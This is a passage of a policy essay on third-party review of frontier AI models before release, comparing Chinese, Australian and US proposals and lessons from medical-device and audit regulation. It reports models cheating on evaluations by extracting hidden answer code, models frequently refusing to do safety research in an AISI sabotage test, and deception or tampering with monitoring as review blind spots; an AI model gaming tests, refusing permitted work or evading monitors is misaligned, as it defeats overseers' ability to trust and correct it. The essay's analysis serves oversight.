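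The accompanying technical standard is unusually concrete. It requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the company tests the model on a random sample of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. This last requirement is sensible because a company could otherwise pass by building a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

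The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values", including criticism that the authorities regard as subversive. The list then covers discrimination, infringement of people's rights and commercial misconduct. The tests provide little evidence of whether a model can find software flaws or help someone make a weapon. The reviewer is also part of the state and the Communist Party, so it is not independent of political direction in any useful sense.

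China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, which suggests that a government can make developers wait for approval and still have a large and fast-moving AI industry. Approval for catastrophic risk might take longer, because establishing what a model could do in the hands of a determined expert is much harder than counting acceptable answers.

The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model and use it internally without filing, and the rules were not designed to protect foreigners who download a model's weights. The British committee is worried about these models.

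Some people in China want reviewers to look at more than content. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese companies, universities and state bodies. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers or governments set the thresholds in advance and remain able to shut a system down.

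### Australia's proposal, and countries further behind

Australia's government has considered mandatory checks before release. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, and suggested applying them to general-purpose models too, because nobody can foresee everything such a model might do. One guardrail would have required developers to test their models. Another would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets the rules, which the developer, a private assessor or a public body might have carried out.

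If developers could assess themselves, the proposal would have amounted to a compulsory safety report, whereas assessment by a public body might have become a form of approval. The department also asked whether to put the guardrails into existing laws or write a new AI Act. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan set the guardrails aside in favour of existing laws, and promised A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute that would test models and advise regulators.

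Many countries have less than this. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. They found that most had created institutions and assigned responsibilities, but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents. This method will miss secret arrangements such as the American framework, but governments elsewhere can make little use of a framework that developers in their countries cannot read.

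## Who should review: a public agency or licensed private firms

Six American companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company is to strengthen its internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess them, and set up a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The deadlines followed in December, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

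The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and how independent they must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the objection is fair, because a firm that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently be hired to assess them.

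A law could close this gap by having a government agency review models or by licensing private firms to do so. A government can also contract out the examination of a model and still decide for itself whether the model may go on sale. Several of the proposals below do this, so they are hard to classify as either public or private.

### A government that can refuse

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that it was no longer enough for developers to publish their safety practices. The proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a computing-power threshold in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei based the proposal on the FAA but left open whether the testing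 would be done by an agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic published more detail at the same time in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

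The framework seems to ask less of the outside reviewer than Amodei's essay does. Developers would test their own models and engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of those tests and the company's risk reports. A reviewer who reads test results can notice a badly designed test but may miss a danger that nobody tested for. Anthropic suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and tighten it as evaluators improve.

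Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing by "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under the new proposal, the government could stop internal training and internal use as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access". Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. This request is understandable, since the government had taken Anthropic's best models offline for 19 days without publishing its reasons.

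*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, describes a purely public system. CAISI would examine each frontier model before release and block any that failed. Blocks would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. CAISI already belongs to the department that runs export controls, and it could use classified information more easily than a private firm.

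CAISI has a budget of $15 million, about 0.2% of what the FDA had in 2024. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, whether it reviews models itself or supervises other reviewers. The FDA reviews far more products, so a much smaller budget than the FDA's might be enough to cover a handful of frontier developers.

Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can be very slow, citing in the memo a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Sexton also acknowledges that a president could use CAISI's power over releases for reasons other than safety. A bigger budget would not reduce that risk, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic. Congress could instead make the reviewer fully independent of any department, as it did with the NTSB.

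### When a developer proposes the rules

Critics accuse developers who call for regulation of trying to burden their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", and replies that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit. Outsiders can't check that claim about motives. The November essay has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives: the rules have to bind all developers because even if most behave well, one that doesn't can put the public at risk.

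Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that Anthropic should decide how the industry is regulated, because it was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to comparing METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for Anthropic, with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no similar penalties behind it. Karpf's objection, written in September, is strong against voluntary monitoring but weaker against the November proposals, which would let the government block a model.

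Whether Anthropic's rules would shut out competitors depends partly on the thresholds. Much of the cost of a review is the same for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens the smallest company covered most. The rules would cover a start-up with no sales if it had spent just over $1 billion on research and its model passed the computing threshold. Such a company can probably afford a reviewer, and its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

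The suspicion is stronger for open-weight releases. Because nobody can recall published weights, a sensible government would refuse doubtful models more often if their developers planned to publish the weights. Anthropic sells access to its models and does not publish their weights, so this burden would fall on its competitors. Treating open-weight releases more strictly has a good safety reason, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

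### Licensed reviewers in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for private review is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under the bill, the government would license private reviewers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the largest developers would have to retain one.

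Section 5, which contains this requirement, applies only to "very large" developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $30 billion but earned little revenue would be exempt, however capable its model. This makes it hard to argue that section 5 would keep newcomers out, but it means some newcomers might build very dangerous models without a licensed reviewer.

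Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years fall into a lower tier. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed it, much as in Illinois. An IVO's job is harder because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. It requires them to consider more efficient algorithms and chips. This seems odd, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold. As drafted, the law could gradually stop covering models as dangerous as the ones it was written for.

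#### Getting a licence and losing it

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

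The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the reviewer lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. The reviewer would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This last rule is severe, since accountants do not automatically lose their licences when a client's accounts turn out to be wrong, and it gives reviewers a strong reason to write down every doubt.

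The legal standard is more questionable. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. A private firm would therefore decide whether a model's usefulness justified a small chance of mass death. FDA staff make similar judgements about drugs, but they are public officials, and they have trial results for the benefits as well as the harms. It would make more sense for the IVO to estimate the risk and for an official who answers to elected politicians to weigh it against the benefits.

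#### Access and deadlines

The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and confidential information, and the IVO must describe any important limits on its work in its report. This puts IVOs in a better position than auditors under the Illinois law, whose notes the developer may restrict. These rules apply to models used internally as well as those on sale.

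| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously | At least every 6 months |
| The developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days after the developer's answer |
| The developer sends the findings and this opinion to the Commerce Department, and publishes a summary and a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
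| The IVO reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| The IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary | 72 hours after identifying it |

Sending the report to both parties at once is a good idea because it keeps the developer from negotiating the wording of the official version. The signed opinion is also useful because, if a developer answers a serious warning with a vague promise, the IVO has to state within a week whether the promise is adequate.

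But the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the advice. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access or missing a report. It sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, although the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Where those rules did not require action, a developer could disclose that its reviewer thought its safeguards inadequate and carry on, unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

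#### Protection from lawsuits

If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims could not sue over property losses, even if the IVO had lied, so a hospital chain whose computers were destroyed could not recover anything from it.

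There is a reasonable case for giving reviewers some immunity. The bill defines a catastrophe much as California and Illinois do, and a small reviewer could not pay for a disaster on that scale. Few insurers would cover one. Without protection, perhaps nobody would take the job. However, the possibility of being sued also makes reviewers careful, and under the bill almost the only thing left to keep them careful is the threat of losing their licence. A cap on damages would have protected reviewers from ruin while keeping more of their liability.

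### Continuous assessment without a decision on release

The bill does not require an IVO to approve a model before its release. Suppose an IVO reports in January and the developer releases a much more capable model in March. The developer must publish its own safety report by then, but the next IVO report may not be due until July. The IVO may have seen the new model during its continuing work, and would have to report quickly if the model undermined an earlier finding. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time. The bill allows all of this to happen before the release but does not ensure that it does.

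Sexton considers it a critical gap that neither the IVO nor the government ever has to decide whether to block a model. The gap matters most for open-weight releases.

In other respects continuous assessment is better than a single check. A reviewer that follows a developer all year can learn about a dangerous model during the months when only the company's staff are using it, and can notice if the developer weakens a safeguard after release. Continuous assessment also doesn't delay a harmless model because a reviewer is busy. Congress could combine the two approaches by keeping the six-monthly reports and requiring an IVO's written opinion before any release that is hard to reverse.

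The bill also depends on firms that mostly do not exist yet. The duty to retain an IVO begins up to a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with spare capacity, so if no firm qualifies, the duty never begins. The drafters evidently expected some difficulty, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain.

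If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Stanton reports that Senate Democrats, who will take control in January, plan to make AI regulation a priority, although one academic expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. A new version could use both public and private reviewers. The sponsors' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had one section on CAISI and others on independent verification.

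### Breast implants and the reviewers who announced their visits

The European Union has relied on private reviewers for medical devices since the 1990s. The maker of a breast implant or an artificial hip chooses a "notified body", usually a private company designated by a national government, and cannot sell the device without that body's certificate. IVOs would not have this power to block a sale.

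TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP had told TÜV Rheinland that it used medical-grade silicone, but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial kind. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

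The FDA sent an inspector to PIP in 2000, when the company was selling saline-filled implants in the United States, and warned it about serious manufacturing problems. This does not prove that public inspectors are better, because the product was different and France's own regulator failed to notice the fraud for years.

The PIP case shows more clearly the danger of defining a reviewer's duties too narrowly. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. PIP's purchase records might have provided that evidence, because they would have shown how little medical silicone it was buying. An AI developer could similarly show its reviewer one version of a model and release another, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone, since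 fine-tuning often continues until shortly before release. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to records and systems on request, which should make such a switch easier to detect, but it would not require them to check that the released model is the one they assessed.

Manufacturers could also choose among dozens of notified bodies, some much stricter than others. In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design, and found reviewers who seemed willing to help them get it certified. AI developers would also choose their own IVOs, and if there were many IVOs, a developer could look for a lenient one.

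The EU tightened its rules for notified bodies in 2017. Experts from several countries now examine each body before it can work under the new law, and notified bodies must make unannounced inspections. The changes improved oversight but left fewer bodies to do the reviews. There had been about 80 before the reform, but only about 20 had qualified when the rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed more than 8,000 applications under the new rules and received about 2,000 certificates. A review commonly took between 13 and 18 months.

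More than 20,000 old medical device certificates were due to expire by 2024, and hospitals feared losing devices they relied on. The EU had made private reviewers more trustworthy by disqualifying or discouraging many of them, and the remaining ones had fallen behind. The EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 so that manufacturers could keep selling on the old certificates while reviewers caught up. An AI law could easily face the same shortage, because it would start with far fewer qualified reviewers than Europe had for medical devices.

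### Enron and the inspector of auditors

Listed companies have to publish accounts that a private auditor has checked. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, while also earning consulting fees from it. Enron was hiding large debts in partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Until then the accounting profession had mostly policed itself, with the big firms checking one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review at about the time Enron collapsed.

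Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Private firms still do the audits, but the board registers them, sets standards, inspects some of their work, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The board's inspections show that private reviewers need close supervision. In 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, and the accounts in those cases may still have been correct. But auditors had detailed standards, long experience and an inspector that had existed for two decades, so it would be surprising if new AI reviewers did better.

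The FRONTIER Act would provide for a supervisor from the start, apparently because lawmakers learned from Enron. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But the Commerce Department would need its own experts on frontier models to interpret the result, and CAISI's budget would have to grow even if private firms did all the routine work.

Andersen's fate also suggests that the threat of losing a licence has limits. After prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents, its clients left and it stopped auditing, which reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. (The Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.) When KPMG, one of those four, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled, partly because they were reluctant to destroy another firm. If only three IVOs could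 assess frontier models, an official might hesitate to revoke a licence for the same reason, and the IVOs might get away with poor work. Licensing many more could reduce that risk, but they might then compete to be lenient.

### Conditions for a reviewer worth having

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, or do more to protect companies than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law leaves employers much discretion to decide whether it applies to them. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18.

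The organisation's earlier *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial reviewers need freedom to choose what they investigate and how they describe their findings. IVOs would have only some of this freedom. They could request any records they reasonably needed, but section 5 covers only catastrophic risk, so they would have no duty to assess discrimination, or a danger that might kill 40 people at a time. This narrow scope makes sense because specialists are scarce, but customers may take a favourable report as a verdict on the whole model.

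Over a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter says that frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings. It also asks each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This last condition would cost little and is valuable because one reviewer's silence is more noticeable if another has raised an alarm. The FRONTIER Act requires only one IVO for each developer.

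Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the Forum's separate and more detailed independence standard. The standard's employment check misses people who recently left an AI company, used to consult for one, or have a job offer from one. The standard requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but does not clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

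These gaps don't show that anyone has changed a finding, so they can't establish Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". But they matter in such a small field, where the companies under review employ many of the people qualified to review them and can pay far more. American law at least partly addresses this problem in company auditing. If an auditor leaves to become the finance chief of a company they audited, their former firm can't audit that company for a year. The FRONTIER Act leaves such details to later regulations, so its promise of independence is hard to judge from the text alone.

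### Speed, expertise, politics and secrets

Public and private reviewers can both be slow, and a shortage of qualified people slows either kind. People who prefer private reviewers often expect them to be quicker because they can hire and pay as they like, and the EPA did take years over some chemicals it was supposed to review in three months. But European device makers have waited more than a year for private reviewers, while the US government approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. The FRONTIER Act's system would be fast mainly because no release has to wait for the IVO, and Congress could give a public system the same feature.

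Private firms may find it easier to match AI companies' salaries, but governments can attract good testers when they try, as Britain has with AISI. An agency would also see every developer's models, so it could notice when a weakness in one company's model was likely to exist in another's. A private firm might have to keep such a finding confidential. Governments that contract out all the testing risk depending on engineers whose work they cannot easily check, as the FAA did with Boeing, so any system needs some technical staff in government.

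The clearest advantage of private reviewers is that they are less exposed to political pressure, but the FRONTIER Act uses only part of this advantage. An IVO would reach its findings without instructions from the White House, and the developer would have to publish at least a redacted version of them. If such a report had existed in June, outsiders could have compared it with the directive against Anthropic. But the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model, and the Secretary's appointee could revoke an IVO's licence. A private reviewer is also more exposed to pressure from the developer that pays it. Officials such as the fixed-term members of an independent board are protected from both kinds of pressure, but none of the American proposals described here would use such a board.

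An agency is the better choice for tests that involve government secrets. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon may require knowing which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is classified. Private staff can obtain security clearances, as defence contractors' employees do, but this takes time. A developer may also worry about its own secrets, either because a firm that reviews its competitors might reveal them or because documents it gives to an agency might become public. The FRONTIER Act addresses the second worry by exempting IVO reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests, but this means most people will only ever see the developer's redacted version. CAISI and the intelligence agencies could run the few tests that need classified knowledge, and licensed firms could examine everything else.

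## What a reviewer can find out before release

A reviewer can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do one dangerous thing. Showing that it is safe is much harder, because the reviewer has limited time and people will later use the model in ways and with tools that nobody tested. What the reviewer finds depends heavily on what the developer lets them see and on how rare the failures are.

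### What there is to examine

Reviewers often begin by testing for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network. They prefer to test a version of the model without refusals or filters, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the model declined to help.

Safeguards need a separate test, in which experts try to defeat them and record how much effort it takes. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for some kinds of request the effort needed to defeat them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI compared four leading models and found that the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Since experts can apparently defeat any model's safeguards, a pass-or-fail result would be of little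 use. A review body would have to decide how expensive an attack must be before the safeguards are good enough.

A model might also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research.

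A reviewer checking whether the weights are secure examines networks, buildings and staff permissions more than the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

The developer may also have written a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and what the argument leaves out. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) did this with an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The section relied substantially on private evidence, so a reader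 of the public version could not have checked it properly.

### How much access supports how much confidence

A member of the public can find failures in a model on sale, but cannot switch off its filters to see what it could do without them. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for the deeper access that reviewers may get.

| Level | Time and access | What the reviewer might conclude | What the reviewer could still miss |
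|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few private documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | Abilities that take special skill to bring out; any concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company tested the model as it claimed and followed its release procedure | Problems in whatever the reviewer did not sample; secret training runs |
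| 3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions as the company makes them | The company has carried out no large training run in secret | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

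At level 1, the reviewer mostly takes the company's word for anything beyond the test results. Starting at level 2, reviewers confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

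Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 review, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for higher levels. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on AI development, so time is likely to be the tighter limit. The American framework gives officials at most 30 days with a model, which is enough for level 1 but not for level 2. A reviewer that stays with a developer all year, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would, could do a more thorough review.

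### What recent reviews found

METR (2026) published its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the limited launch began. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning (the text it writes while working through a problem). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. The published account does not give the number of days METR had for the review.

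METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

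| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of rival models. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores. Seven months earlier, METR had put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, but the test had since become too easy to measure the newest models reliably.

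OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally block conclusions that relied on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the review as formal oversight. The findings gave OpenAI no reason to hold the model back, and it went on general release on 9 July (Callahan, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*).

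Reviews have had a more visible effect on safeguards than on release dates. In September 2025 AISI described how it and CAISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities, using private tools and details of the safeguards. Review by agreement probably works best in cases like this, because the developer also wants the vulnerabilities fixed. This work is weaker evidence of what happens when testers find a danger that the developer cannot easily fix.

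METR has also reviewed models that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered four weeks. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check.

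Reviewers can examine a model only after release if its developer publishes the weights without involving them first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The assessment was useful to people defending computer networks but came too late to affect the release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. The three that METR did without the developer's involvement were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, which are also Chinese and open-weight.

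The public may see less of CAISI's work. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't judge whether its tests are good or whether developers act on the results.

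### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a reviewer needs enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials.

A reviewer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 3 million to show that they occur less than once in a million. If one failure occurs during testing, the first figure rises to roughly 4,700. If a service handled 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 100 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were bad recipes, but not if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

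Running three million trials is practical if they are short questions and a computer can mark the answers, but much less so if each is a long task. At an hour each, they would take more than 340 years of running time, though a company can run many at once. Reviewers of a frontier model can't use the failure rates of its parts instead, as aircraft engineers do.

Experts who search for failures can find in an afternoon what random testing would miss for months. Finding a failure proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into it. The average failure rate is the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one request in a million that defeats the safeguards can use it again and share it.

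### Testing the wrong requests

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, but before release there is no real use to sample. A reviewer can invent requests or use records from an older model, but people may use a new one quite differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as still immature. CAISI makes the more basic criticism that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

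Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test models for an imagined typical adult. Their in-house testers are mostly technical professionals, who may recognise manipulation that a child would take for friendly conversation. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months. A reviewer could recruit more varied testers before release, but could detect these slow harms only by watching real use afterwards.

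Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to certify a system by sampling. A public authority first sets the failure rate it will accept and the conditions the certificate will cover. A statistical test then estimates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without access to its internals. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the tail of the curve gives the probability of failure even if no failure occurred during the test. The test can therefore use far fewer trials than the 3/*p* rule requires. A second step averages the results over many inputs.

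The saving depends on how well a bell curve fits the scores, especially far out in the tail, where there are few data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, and give language models reading mistyped text as an example. The averaging step can also require many inputs, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. Bounding an average to within one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs.

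Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, whose operating conditions an authority could plausibly describe. Describing those conditions would be much harder for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, so it doesn't cover the people whom reviewers of frontier models worry about most.

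The first half of the proposal seems more useful here than the second. An official would have to state publicly, before seeing any results, how much risk is acceptable, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave that judgement to private verifiers.

### What it takes to show that a model helps people

The fear about biological weapons is that someone with the model could do what they could not do without it. Researchers call this difference "uplift". Measuring it well requires a comparison group, much as in a clinical trial.

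*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. During the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

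That main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

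This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but too few people finished to rule out a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, at the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not test how much the models could help more skilled people.

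The paper appeared almost six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. No reviewer could fit such a trial into 30 days. Reviewers therefore rely on quicker tests, such as written questions about virology, but these can mislead. Models were already outscoring experts on some of these tests when the trial found that they gave novices little measurable help in the lab. A sensible compromise would be to run large trials every year or two and use them to work out which quick tests predict uplift. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

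### Models that recognise a test, and tests that reach the outside world

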